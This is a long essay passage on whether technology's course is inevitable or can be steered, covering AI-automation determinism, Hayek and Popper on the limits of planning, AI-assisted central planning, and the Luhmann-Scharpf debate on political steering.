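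Scale matters partly because small advantages accumulate. If two economies start out equal and one grows 2 per cent a year faster, it will be 8 per cent larger after four years, which a government can ignore until the next election, and twice as large after thirty-five years.

Dafoe calls his mechanism military-economic adaptationism. States and firms adopt different technologies and forms of organisation for many reasons, and some of these choices make them richer or stronger in war. Rivals that don't copy them lose territory, customers or influence. Over time the survivors come to resemble one another, although none of them set out to produce that result. Japan, for example, had kept most foreigners out for two centuries when an American squadron forced its way into Edo Bay in 1853. Within twenty years it had conscription and a railway.

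This mechanism gives Engels's sum of countless wills the steady direction it lacked. In Dafoe's account, competition removes societies that fall too far behind, even if people want entirely different things. He treats the mechanism as a special case of a broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism, in which other pressures, such as the tastes of cyclists, can also decide which technologies survive. Constructivist explanations therefore fit into the same theory.

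The theory implies that countries with more to fear from rivals will adopt new technology faster. Milner and Solstad found roughly this in *Technological Change and the International System*, a study of two centuries of technology adoption. Countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states. Milner and Solstad argue that leaders who fear attack or coercion are more willing to enact policies that speed up adoption.

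Their finding supports Dafoe, but it also shows where his mechanism is weak. Competition worked through policies that leaders chose, and leaders with fewer rivals chose them less readily. The pressure therefore varies, and less rivalry between states would give governments more freedom to choose. The finding also concerns technologies that mostly came from abroad, so it is better evidence about how fast inventions spread than about what people invent.

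Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, prefers the historian Alex Roland's image, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. People decide twice, once when they invent a technology and again when they use it. Dafoe could accept this and still answer that a state will feel it has little choice but to follow once a hostile neighbour has gone through the door.

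### A stream flowing into a valley

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *The future of AI is already written* (October 2025). They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, rather than to the captain of a ship, as people like to imagine it. People can put up barriers, but these "only delay the inevitable". They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have fixed the course of civilisation "to a first approximation", and that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it decides.

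They support this with two kinds of evidence. The first is that inventors often make the same invention independently at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the modern process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany first ran their jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed for a patent on the telephone on 14 February 1876, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design the same day. Barnett and colleagues add a recent case. They estimate from the chipmaker NVIDIA's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

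Societies that developed separately provide the other kind of evidence. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the ancestors of the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than ten thousand years. Yet both societies had irrigated fields, street grids, money, tax officials, a hereditary nobility and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They compare these similarities to those between the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved much the same camera-like structure separately.

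They anticipate the reply that governments have held some technologies back. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many states built them despite efforts to stop the spread. Britain once banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years. Human cloning looks like a real exception, but they think it would take decades to bring any competitive advantage, so a single generation without it is little evidence that governments can prevent a technology. They claim that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Governments may still delay such a technology or regulate its use.

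Barnett and colleagues think AI fits that description because machines can in principle do any task. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a factory can make a thousand robots for a thousand rooms. They conclude that firms and countries that automate fully will outcompete those that only give their workers better tools. They welcome this because they expect it to bring great abundance and medical cures, and they end by inviting software engineers to apply for a job.

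### That it comes, when it comes, and who controls it

The thesis combines claims about whether a technology will appear, roughly when, in what form, and under whose control. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The double inventions show that a particular inventor is seldom indispensable. If Hall had died young, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But Hall and Héroult had learned the same chemistry and could expect to sell the metal in the same industrial economy. So cases like theirs cannot show what would have happened if governments, or a whole civilisation, had wanted something else. They are also a biased sample, because an invention nobody made leaves no patent filings to compare.

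Separate societies are better evidence, because Spanish and Mexican engineers had no teachers in common. Spain got its zero from India by way of the Arabs, but the peoples of Mesoamerica invented their own. Writing, cities and bureaucracies also arose separately. Societies with similar problems are therefore likely to arrive at some of the same basic techniques.

Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, weakens the point with the example of the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues count among the things that civilisations invented separately. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but built no carts. Historians usually explain this by the lack of draught animals. Drago replies that people can push carts themselves, and that the Incas had llamas. He also cites Roman concrete, whose recipe was lost for nearly two thousand years, and a Greek machine of the second century BC for calculating the movements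 of the heavens, which had no equal until the fourteenth century. His examples show that a society may have the ingredients of a useful technology for centuries and not use it. They do not quite show that it could have done without the technology forever, since, as Drago admits, carts now drive through Mexico City.

The determinist case is weakest on timing, and some of Barnett and colleagues' own evidence counts against it. Writing began in Mesopotamia more than two thousand years before it did in Mexico. Whittle patented his jet engine in 1930, but the Air Ministry was not interested, and in 1935 he let the patent lapse because he could not spare the five-pound renewal fee. The engine first ran seven years after he patented it. Lack of money and official indifference caused most of that delay, which mattered to Britain once it was at war in 1939.

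Drago gives more recent cases in which people deliberately brought a technology forward, which he calls differential technological development. The United States reached the Moon in 1969 because its government paid for a project that no market would have funded. Solar power was too expensive to compete until governments subsidised it. The price of solar panels has fallen by about a fifth each time the total number ever made doubled, so after ten doublings a panel costs about 11 per cent of its original price. Whoever pays for the early doublings makes the technology cheap sooner for everybody. Drago exaggerates when he says renewables produce close to half of electricity, since the worldwide share in 2025 was about a third, but the error doesn't affect his main point. He even counts the AI industry as an example, because OpenAI began as a non-profit with wealthy donors who expected no return,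 and Google published the design behind today's language models when it could have kept it secret. Someone else might well have made the same discoveries later, but these decisions would still have made the technology arrive sooner.

A single decision can matter even more. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. A nuclear war that autumn would have upset any forecast that humanity will invent roughly the same things in roughly the same order.

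The telephone best illustrates how a technology's form and control can remain open even when its invention is expected. Bell and Gray were both working on it, and somebody was going to patent it in the 1870s. In the United States, Bell's patents gave one private company a monopoly until the 1890s, while in Germany the imperial post office ran the telephones. Callers in Boston and Berlin used much the same device, so the device did not determine who controlled the service. Barnett and colleagues themselves note that writing appeared on clay in Mesopotamia, bamboo in China and bark paper in Mexico, though they see only a difference of local materials.

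Technology can take different forms without anyone choosing them. Chinese printers used movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it had much less effect in China than in Europe, partly because a Chinese printer needed thousands of characters and a European printer needed only a few dozen letters. This is a good argument against the idea that a machine has the same effects everywhere, but it doesn't do much to show that politics can direct those effects, since no government had designed the Chinese script with printing in mind.

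The dispute over AI is about form and control. Drago wants companies to build systems that help people complete a task, small models that individuals control, and powerful tools for narrow purposes. He suggests that many customers and quick feedback could make such products cheaper and better, as happened with solar panels, but concedes that he can't guarantee it. Barnett and colleagues had already argued that full automation will win because it removes the human bottleneck. If they are right about the economics, Dafoe's mechanism would work in their favour, and firms that insisted on human help would lose customers. But neither the aluminium process nor the Aztec street grid supports this forecast about costs.

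Drago's most serious charge is that nothing could refute the thesis. Barnett and colleagues first write that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions exist, and later limit the claim to technologies with decisive advantages. Any technology that people held back can then be classed as lacking decisive advantages or as merely late. The charge is fair unless someone specifies in advance which technologies qualify and how long a delay may last. A delay of ten years might be consistent with the thesis, but a delay of 150 years would amount to prevention for everyone now alive.

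### What belief in inevitability does

*Water Above the Ocean*, by a self-described technodeterminist, accepts Barnett and colleagues' view of where technology is heading but argues that the route matters. Britain was bound to lose its empire, as Eustace had foreseen. Yet the United States, Canada and India became independent in very different ways, and in India the process killed hundreds of thousands of people and displaced millions. An inevitable outcome can also be delayed, just as water can stay in lakes and glaciers far above the sea for a very long time. Anyone who hastens full automation leaves society less time to prepare for it, and has to argue that the earlier arrival is worth the lost time.

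Barnett and colleagues cannot avoid that argument by appealing to inevitability, as Weishaupt did to reassure himself. Drago calls this attitude technocalvinism, after Calvin's doctrine that God has already decided whom he will save, and notes that Mechanize would hardly need to recruit for something that will happen anyway. The recruiting is consistent with the company's position, which is only that people can choose the speed. But that makes the company responsible for the speed, and the case for hurrying rests on the promised cures and abundance.

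Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, doubt that experts can settle whether AI will transform society. They distinguish sceptics from "transformationalists", who expect artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks) to change society profoundly. In each camp, some are sure and others speak only of probabilities. The camps disagree about whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead one can sensibly forecast, and whether technical progress will keep accelerating. Fisher and Severini hold that science cannot prove an answer to any of these questions, so people answer them from their view of history.

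Past forecasts give Fisher and Severini some support. The American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal output and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The sceptical forecaster Theodore Modis fitted a levelling curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to settle at around 72 per cent, but about 92 per cent of Americans are now online. Still, Fisher and Severini overstate how philosophical the dispute is. Counting users showed that Modis's forecast was wrong. The economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that AI which learns from people would not do better than people can likewise be checked against what AI systems do, and progress since then has gone against him.

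The belief that nobody chooses technology's course also affects politics, whether or not it is true. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which analyses US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, reports that industry witnesses repeatedly described the technology as unstoppable. William Dally of NVIDIA told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal concluded that attempts to pause or curb AI were not feasible. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, find that people who fear AI, people who want to accelerate it and people who criticise its present harms all narrow the options in the same way. This seems overstated for those who fear AI most, since the paper's example is an institute that calls for an international halt and so presumably thinks AI can be stopped.

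Jedlička compares such effects to a run on a bank, in which customers who expect a failure withdraw their money and so cause it. Fisher and Severini describe a similar effect among AI developers. Those who are certain that transformative AI is coming, and that whoever builds it first will gain a lasting advantage, have reason to hurry, which gives their rivals reason to hurry too. Part of the competition in Dafoe's mechanism may therefore come from the competitors' beliefs about the future. If those beliefs changed, a real military or economic advantage would remain, but the competitors might race for it less recklessly.

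## What planners cannot know

Even if people chose every invention freely and no rival hurried them, liberal critics of planning would still doubt that a government could plan the result. The facts it needs are scattered among millions of people, and some of those facts do not exist yet.

### Ferguson's stumbling nations

Adam Ferguson, whom Rohbeck cited against Koselleck, gave an early version of the argument. In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), he wrote that nations "stumble upon establishments" that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". He gave the examples of the first man who claimed a field and meant to leave it to his heirs, not seeing that he was laying the foundation of civil law, and the first man who followed a leader, not seeing that he was setting an example of permanent subordination, which greedy people would use to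 take his property.

Ferguson distrusted stories about wise founders such as Romulus and Lycurgus. He thought they had only led people who were already inclined towards the same institutions. He added that anyone who makes plans for others will meet opposition from everyone who likes to make his own.

Ferguson gives no reason to expect that institutions nobody designed will be good, since in his example the first man to follow a leader ends up robbed. Later liberals have still tended to quote him in praise of such institutions.

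Ferguson also exaggerated when he wrote that "no constitution is formed by concert". Twenty years after his book appeared, fifty-five delegates met in Philadelphia and wrote the United States Constitution. They borrowed from colonial charters and British practice, and they did not foresee that national parties would soon take over the election of presidents, so he was partly right. But the delegates expected mistakes. George Mason told them their plan would certainly be defective, and they included a procedure for amending it.

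### Hayek and the price of tin

Ferguson did not explain why a planner should do worse than people who stumble upon their institutions, a question economists took up in the twentieth century. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that socialist planners could not calculate, because machines and raw materials have no meaningful prices unless owners buy and sell them. The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered that a planning board could set the prices itself, raising them when shortages appeared and lowering them when goods piled up.

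The economist Friedrich Hayek thought calculation was the smaller problem. Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that if one mind had all the relevant facts, the best use of resources would follow by pure logic, but no mind ever has them. He was willing to leave scientific knowledge to a panel of well-chosen experts, but he thought they could not collect knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. These facts change from day to day. Statistics also omit them, because statisticians have to lump together goods that differ in location and quality, and those differences may determine how someone should use the goods. Some of this knowledge is also hard to put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi later called such knowledge tacit. A cyclist, for example, can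 keep her balance without being able to say how.

Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should decide. They know little about the rest of the economy, but he thought prices gave them the information they needed. His example is tin. If someone finds a new use for it or a source of supply fails, users do not need to know which has happened. They only need to notice that tin costs more and use less of it.

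Suppose a country uses 100 tonnes of tin a year at 20,000 dollars a tonne: 50 for food cans, 30 for solder and 20 for pewter tankards. A mine closes, and supply falls to 80 tonnes. The canners could save 15 tonnes by using a thinner coating, which is worthwhile once tin costs more than 24,000 dollars a tonne. The tankard makers would drop their cheapest line above 26,000, saving 5 tonnes. The solder makers would give up tin only above 60,000. The price therefore rises to about 26,000, at which the canners and tankard makers together use 20 tonnes less, and the solder makers pay more for the same amount as before.

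A planning office that knew only the tonnages might cut every firm's tin by a fifth. The solder makers would lose 6 tonnes, each worth at least 60,000 dollars to them. The canners would keep 5 tonnes they would have given up for 24,000 each, and the tankard makers would keep one they would have given up for 26,000. The equal cut would cost the country at least 214,000 dollars more than the price rise did. To do better, the office would have to know the prices at which each firm would give up tin. The firms may never have worked these out, and each would have a reason to exaggerate if the office asked.

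Prices depend on what people can pay, so in the tin example a rich collector of tankards could outbid a poor family that lives on tinned food. Prices also include only the costs that buyers and sellers bear. The price of leaded petrol covered the additive but not the harm to children who breathed the exhaust. A government could tax or ban lead without knowing every driver's circumstances. It needed evidence that lead is poisonous, which is the kind of knowledge Hayek left to experts. His argument is therefore much stronger against a ministry that allocates tin than against one that regulates a dangerous technology.

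Technology also matters to the argument because Hayek held that economic problems arise only when something changes. An economy that made the same goods by the same methods every year would be fairly easy to plan. Soviet history fits this. According to an IMF article (2025), Soviet planners could manage standardised operations but faltered when technology was uncertain, because they had no benchmarks for judging their factories.

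### Popper and tomorrow's knowledge

Hayek's planner lacks facts that somebody has. Karl Popper, who also came from Vienna, turned to facts that nobody has yet. His target was historicism, the view that social scientists can discover the laws of history and foretell its next stage. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, he said that he had earlier shown only that historicism was a poor method. He now claimed to have refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". The argument runs:

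1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicism aims at such a theory, so it fails.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which Popper defends by arguing that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. If a physicist could state on Monday what she will discover on Friday, she would have discovered it on Monday.

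In a speech in September 1933, for example, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as moonshine. Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An official drawing up an energy plan in 1930 for the year 1960 could not have known whether to include nuclear power stations. Engels's hope of running production on a definite plan meets the same difficulty, since the plan would have to allow for machines that nobody has thought of. Koselleck makes the same point when he remarks that inventions are unforeseeable, but he doesn't prove it.

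Popper's conclusion still allows some predictions. He accepted predictions about the effects of government policy, such as that a government cannot impose tariffs on food and also lower the cost of living. His first premise, that knowledge strongly influences history, also leaves room for parts of history that it influences much less. Officials can estimate how many seventy-year-olds their country will have in 2060, because those people are in their thirties now. A medical breakthrough would change the figure, but officials can still start building care homes.

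Popper's argument also does not refute technological determinism. It concerns what people can foresee, and Barnett and colleagues could be right that humanity will make its inventions in a roughly fixed order even if nobody knows the order in advance. The argument does count against determinists who predict specific inventions before anyone knows how to make them.

### Rebuilding the whole or repairing a part

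The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* stresses the unity of his thought, and his politics follows closely from his view of science. He wanted governments to treat a reform as a scientist treats a hypothesis, by trying it out and looking for signs that it is wrong. Piecemeal engineers, as he called people who work this way, change one institution at a time, such as health insurance, to remove a specific evil, whereas utopian engineers begin with a blueprint for the whole society.

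Popper's main objection to the utopians is that they cannot learn from their mistakes. If a government changes land ownership, schools, courts and seven other institutions within three years, and the harvest then fails, nobody can tell which reform was to blame. Each of the ten may have helped or harmed, so there are 1,024 possible combinations and only one result to judge them by. Large upheavals also hurt many people, and a government that wants to finish its work will be tempted to silence their complaints, which are its best evidence of mistakes.

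A piecemeal reformer might introduce a training scheme in ten of a country's twenty provinces. If unemployment falls by 3 per cent in those ten and by 1 per cent in the others, the scheme probably explains about 2 points of the fall. Parliament can then extend the scheme, or end it if it has failed.

This works only if people notice an error in time and can undo it. In 1935 Australian scientists imported about a hundred cane toads from Hawaii, bred them, and released the young in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to the beetles and spread across the north of the country, where they poison native animals that try to eat them. There may now be more than 200 million. The intervention was small, but no government can reverse it. The entrenchment Collingridge describes is a slower form of the same problem.

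Popper's defenders can answer that a reformer should also ask beforehand whether a step can be reversed, and insist on a closed trial if it cannot. Putting a few toads in a cage with cane beetles might have been enough. But a closed trial cannot reveal effects that appear only on a large scale, and delay can also do irreversible harm, as when patients die while regulators test a medicine. So a government sometimes has to choose between two irreversible options, and Popper's method does not settle which is better.

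### Who designed the market?

Although Hayek criticized design, he designed a constitution himself. In the last volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1979), he proposed dividing parliament into two assemblies. One would run the government, and the other would make only general rules. Members of the second would sit for fifteen years, and citizens would vote for them once in their lives, at the age of forty-five.

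Hayek's defence is that rules require less knowledge than results. A legislator who decides that contracts are binding does not have to know what tin is used for. This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, since he objected to planning, whereas his own proposal is institutional design. He also advised countries with an established constitutional tradition against adopting it. Yet he still had to guess how people would vote at forty-five, and whether an assembly that nobody could vote out would confine itself to general rules. He therefore accepted that people may reasonably create an institution without knowing how it will turn out, which is all a government has to assume when it wants to set up a regulator for a new technology.

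Michael Polanyi's older brother Karl, an economic historian, rejected the idea that the market had grown without design. "Laissez-faire was planned; planning was not", he wrote in *The Great Transformation* (1944). On his account, British governments deliberately created a national market in labour. The Poor Law of 1834 sharply restricted relief for people able to work, so that they had to live on wages, and enforcing this required a central commission. The reaction had no common programme. From the 1860s, politicians of all parties passed laws on factories, mines and public health, each in response to a particular abuse. The Ideas Letter's *The Next Great Transformation* explains what Polanyi called the "double movement", in which markets expanded and society protected itself against them.

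Hayek wrote that people "stumbled upon" the price system, and Polanyi's history does not quite refute that. Merchants traded tin for centuries before 1834, and no parliament invented the way tin's price rises when a mine closes. Polanyi does show that governments had to build some markets, above all the labour market, by law and against resistance. His claim that planning itself was not planned is less convincing, because campaigners worked for years to win the Ten Hours Act of 1847, which limited the working day of women and young people in textile mills.

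Polanyi argues that people who design markets are planners too, and misjudge the consequences as other planners do. The reformers of 1834 wanted a free market but set off a reaction that ended in laws restricting it, which fits the pattern Ferguson described. The Ideas Letter draws on Polanyi to forecast that AI will disrupt work and status and so provoke a political reaction. It calls the disruption nearly certain but its exact nature unpredictable, much as Koselleck thought conditions were easier to forecast than events.

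### Could AI do the planner's work?

Planners have long hoped that computers would answer Hayek. Near the end of his life, Lange called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a computer network for the whole Soviet economy. According to the Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, the authorities balked at the cost, equivalent to more than a trillion dollars today.

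Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, give the most careful recent argument that AI favours centralisation. They model a business, such as a chain of cafés, with a headquarters and local managers. A manager who owns her café has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she can still use that knowledge if she falls out with headquarters. As long as nobody can transfer the knowledge, the business does better when managers own their cafés, which restates Hayek's conclusion as a theorem.

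AI changes two things in the model. It turns local knowledge into data that headquarters can own, and it lets headquarters deal with more cafés at once. With N cafés, of which headquarters can process K, central ownership is sure to be better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Here λ is the factor by which central coordination raises the return on a manager's effort, and α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the uncoordinated return that she could achieve alone. With eleven cafés and an α of 0.5, λ has to be at least 4.4 if headquarters can process only four of the cafés, but 1.6 is enough if it can process all eleven.

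Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find signs of this shift in American retailing. In the 1980s the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used a computer system to prescribe when each shop should mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987. The four largest retailers' share of the sector has risen from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent.

These are good examples of central control inside a firm. But Mrs. Fields bought flour at a market price, and its customers could go to another bakery if the cookies were stale. A planner for a whole economy would have neither check. The model has a similar gap. It allows managers to combine with headquarters but never with each other, so it leaves out the direct dealings between equals that make up a market. In his published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb doubts that the model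 supports conclusions about command economies. He adds that much tacit knowledge, for instance about marketing and supply chains, is held at headquarters. AI might give this knowledge to a restaurant owner, who could then manage without the chain. Whether the centralizing or the decentralizing effect is stronger probably depends on how many people get access to capable AI.

In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) simulated economies of 150 sectors and gave each system a loss score for failures such as unmet needs, inequality and pollution. The planner's average loss was 0.10, against 0.31 for a simulated market, but Fernández Salguero warns against reading this as a victory for planning. His planner knew exactly which inputs every sector needed, while his firms did not use that information. About 41 per cent of sectors in a typical run had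 no firm at all, and he had fixed the planner's violations of rights at zero. Hayek complained that economists who give all the facts to one mind "assume the problem away", and the simulation makes much the same assumption.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024) that AI could not have foreseen in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide star, because her success depended on too many factors and social influences for anyone to have the data. He also cites a 2017 contest in which 160 research teams used machine learning to predict how the lives of children and their families would turn out (The Regulatory Review, *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, 2025). The teams had years of detailed records and did only slightly better than chance. AI has become much better at forecasting since then. Planners also need to predict totals more than individual lives,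 and totals can be predictable even when individual outcomes are not. An insurer, for example, can estimate how many drivers will crash without knowing which ones. Sunstein's case is strongest for new products and fashions, where there is no steady total to extrapolate.

The Cosmos Institute argued in a March 2026 essay that competition creates knowledge as well as collecting it. When Akio Morita wanted to sell the Walkman in 1979, Sony's research indicated that nobody would buy a tape player that could not record. People discovered that they wanted one only after it was on sale, so even a larger survey would not have revealed the demand. A defender of planning could reply that Morita was a boss overruling his staff, and that a planning AI could also release trial products. But if Sony had rejected the idea, another company could still have tried it, whereas a central planner's refusal would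 have been final. To match the market, the planner would have to let many people back hunches that it considered wrong, which would recreate much of the system it was meant to replace.

The essay is less persuasive when it claims that machines cannot learn judgement, such as a bank manager's sense that a borrower is hiding something. Michael Polanyi thought that no schooling in theory could replace a driver's skill, but some cars now drive themselves.

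### An economy full of AIs

Some critics think that AI will make planning harder as well as easier, because firms and households will use it too. "As AIs increase in power so does the complexity of the economy", according to Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025). A planning AI would have to take the decisions of all the other AIs into account, while they tried to anticipate the planner's.

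The relationships among trading agents could multiply faster than a planner's capacity to follow them. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. If each pair can strike its own bargains, ten times as many agents create about a hundred times as many relationships, and a planner whose capacity has grown tenfold falls behind. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept part of this argument. They call it a "red queen" problem, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place, but they still expect faster communication and stronger models to favour the centre on balance.

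The argument assumes, as Marginal Revolution states outright, that no single AI is far ahead of the rest. A government could make that assumption false by restricting everyone else's AI, or one company could by outgrowing its competitors. APG's *AI and the upside-down world* imagines a free market producing something like central planning, through a monopolist that controls much of production and information and works closely with the state. Thinking Machines, an AI company, agrees with Hayek. In a passage from The Wall Street Journal that DBx (2026) quotes, it argues that a centralised intelligence would face "the same challenge" as central planners. The company has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells tools that let customers adapt AI models to their own work.

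None of these arguments proves that planning by AI is impossible. Martinelli (2024) observes in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* that neither Mises nor Hayek conclusively showed that central planning cannot work in principle. Hayek conceded that it was "just conceptually possible" for a single mind with all the information to reach the market's solution.

Even a successful AI planner would create a political problem. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralised economic power can lead to centralised political power. Whoever ran the planner would decide how much a hospital matters relative to a railway, and better data would not remove the need for that judgement. Citizens who suspected the planner of wasting steel would have no independent prices to check it against and would have to rely on the planner's own information.

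## The case that politics can steer technology

Citizens who cannot check a planner's figures may still be able to choose the rules they are governed by. In 1787 even that was an open question. On 27 October, Alexander Hamilton published *The Fœderalist. No. I*, the first in a series of essays urging New York to ratify the proposed United States Constitution. He repeated a common remark that Americans had to decide whether societies can establish good government "from reflection and choice", or must always depend on "accident and force" for their constitutions.

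Hamilton was asking about institutional design. The Constitution he defended sets out how often voters may replace their representatives, who can block a law and how to change the Constitution itself, but not what the country should look like in 1850. It also allows Congress to grant inventors exclusive rights for a limited time, and Congress passed the first patent act in 1790. The framers could write a rule that would later apply to the telegraph without foreseeing that invention.

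Some of these procedures correct the government's course as conditions change. The Constitution requires a count of the population every ten years, after which Congress redistributes the seats in the House of Representatives, so its drafters did not have to predict how many people would live in each state. The procedure broke down after the 1920 count, which showed for the first time that most Americans lived in towns. Members from rural states that stood to lose seats blocked redistribution for the rest of the decade. In 1929 Congress passed a law that made redistribution almost automatic.

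Americans have also used the amendment procedure to undo a mistake. They banned alcohol by one amendment in 1919 and repealed the ban by another in 1933. But the Constitution protected slavery, and although Americans had chosen its procedures through deliberation, they settled by force the gravest question those procedures had left open. They abolished slavery by amendment only after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers.

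### Can politics steer anything but itself?

A constitution directs the government, but the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, a colleague of Koselleck's at Bielefeld, denied that politics could also direct an industry or a laboratory. He debated this with the political scientist Fritz Scharpf at a congress in Darmstadt in September 1988, and both published their papers the following year.

In Luhmann's theory, modern society consists of specialised systems such as the economy, law, science and politics. These systems are made of communications, not people. Each sorts communications by a two-valued code, such as paying or not paying in the economy, legal or illegal in law, and having power or not having it in politics. A communication can connect only with others in the same code. If a parliament declares that rivers should be clean, the declaration enters a chemical firm's accounts only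 as a cost or a source of revenue. Luhmann called such outside influence "irritation". He concluded that politics can steer only itself. Its decisions have enormous effects on the rest of society, but he did not count those effects as steering.

Luhmann's answer to whether politics can steer society depends on how he defined steering. Mölders (2021), in *Irritation Design*, quotes his definition of it as an attempt to reduce a difference, such as that between how polluted a river is and how polluted a government wants it to be. Luhmann accepted that a government can change which business plans look attractive by banning something or making it expensive. But a firm that responds is still following a business plan, and another firm may go bankrupt. In *Politische Steuerung*, Luhmann wrote that anyone who asks whether a society can be steered must be told no, but only because the question is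 wrongly put. According to Römhildt (2014), in *(Ent-)Politisierung als Erklärungsmuster*, he thought that governments could set signals, watch what happened and revise the signals. He doubted that they could do more, because billions of things happen at once and people react to a policy as soon as it is announced.

Luhmann argued mainly from his theory and illustrated it with failures. He compared economic policy to a rain dance, and the welfare state to inflating cows to get more milk. In a passage that Mölders quotes, he observed that schools and universities keep young people "hanging around" to improve their career prospects when they could have been working. This is a fair example of a system pursuing its own concerns to other people's disadvantage, but it does not show that governments are unable to shorten degree courses.

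In the reply that Hepp and Schmidt (2017) reprint in *Auf der Suche nach der Problemlösungsfähigkeit der Politik*, Scharpf cites four cases in which politics changed what other systems did. Oil companies protested but sold unleaded petrol when environmental law required it. Schools introduced the "new mathematics" when ministries wanted it, and dropped it when the ministries changed their minds. British cost controls led hospitals to withhold transplants and expensive machines from older patients. Even armed forces were beginning to respond to the political will to disarm. Scharpf admitted that he had picked clear and therefore trivial examples. The petrol example is stronger than the schools example, because a limit on lead achieves its purpose once the lead is gone, while a new syllabus shows only that ministries can change what teachers teach, not that pupils learn more.

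Scharpf thought Luhmann had left out the people and organisations that work across systems. A company has a legal department, and a large research institute has a commercial director as well as a scientific one, because neither could survive if its staff understood only one code. A finance minister can guess how currency speculators will react to her decisions without having been one herself. Organisations also depend on law and money, the two means that governments control, so they usually respond when a government changes either.

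He conceded that governments fail to steer, or give up trying, more often than they succeed. A national government has little hold over firms that compete internationally, because it cannot protect those that comply from foreign rivals. A well-organised industry can also become a negotiating partner with a veto. Scharpf (1991) added that socialist states had subjected the economy and science directly to politics, which kept them from doing what they do well.

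Römhildt thinks the two men nearly talked past each other, and their disagreement is partly about what "steering" means. If steering a refinery means getting its managers to care about children's health, a lead limit does not steer it. But the limit reduces the lead children breathe, whatever the managers' reasons for complying. A government that wants to direct technology needs only this kind of influence, so Scharpf's sense of the word is the relevant one here.

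Mayntz and Scharpf (2005), in *Politische Steuerung – Heute?*, returned to the dispute after Luhmann's death. Renate Mayntz, a sociologist, had long worked with Scharpf on why government programmes succeed or fail. They reported that some programmes had met their aims and others had collapsed, and that in the crisis of the 1970s some countries kept nearly full employment while others had mass unemployment. Luhmann could treat the successes as chance variation, but Mayntz and Scharpf looked for the conditions that explained the different outcomes.

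Mayntz and Scharpf also admit that later events brought their findings closer to his. In the decades after 1945, western governments learned to even out booms and slumps, but they have since lost much of that ability. They blame political decisions for this loss, above all the removal of national capital controls, which let investors leave a country whose policies they disliked. Trade and foreign investment grew until 1914, then shrank, and did not regain their old level until the end of the 1980s, so economic integration was not unstoppable. Mayntz and Scharpf compare national economic policy to a yacht race with unreliable compasses and changing winds, where nobody can guarantee an arrival time but the crews can still steer. The comparison is fair, but although governments chose to remove the controls, one government cannot easily bring them back alone.

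### Steering without a forecast

A yacht's crew can check the compass and correct the rudder to hold a rough course without knowing the wind in advance. A thermostat regulates temperature in a similar way, without anyone operating it.

Suppose a house loses 200 watts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. A planner who wants 20 degrees indoors and expects 0 degrees outside sets the heating to a constant 4,000 watts for the winter. If it turns out to be minus 5 outside, the house settles at 15 degrees. With a thermostat, which turns the heating on when the room gets too cold and off when it is warm enough, the heating would average 5,000 watts on the same day and keep the room at about 20 degrees, even though nobody had forecast the cold.

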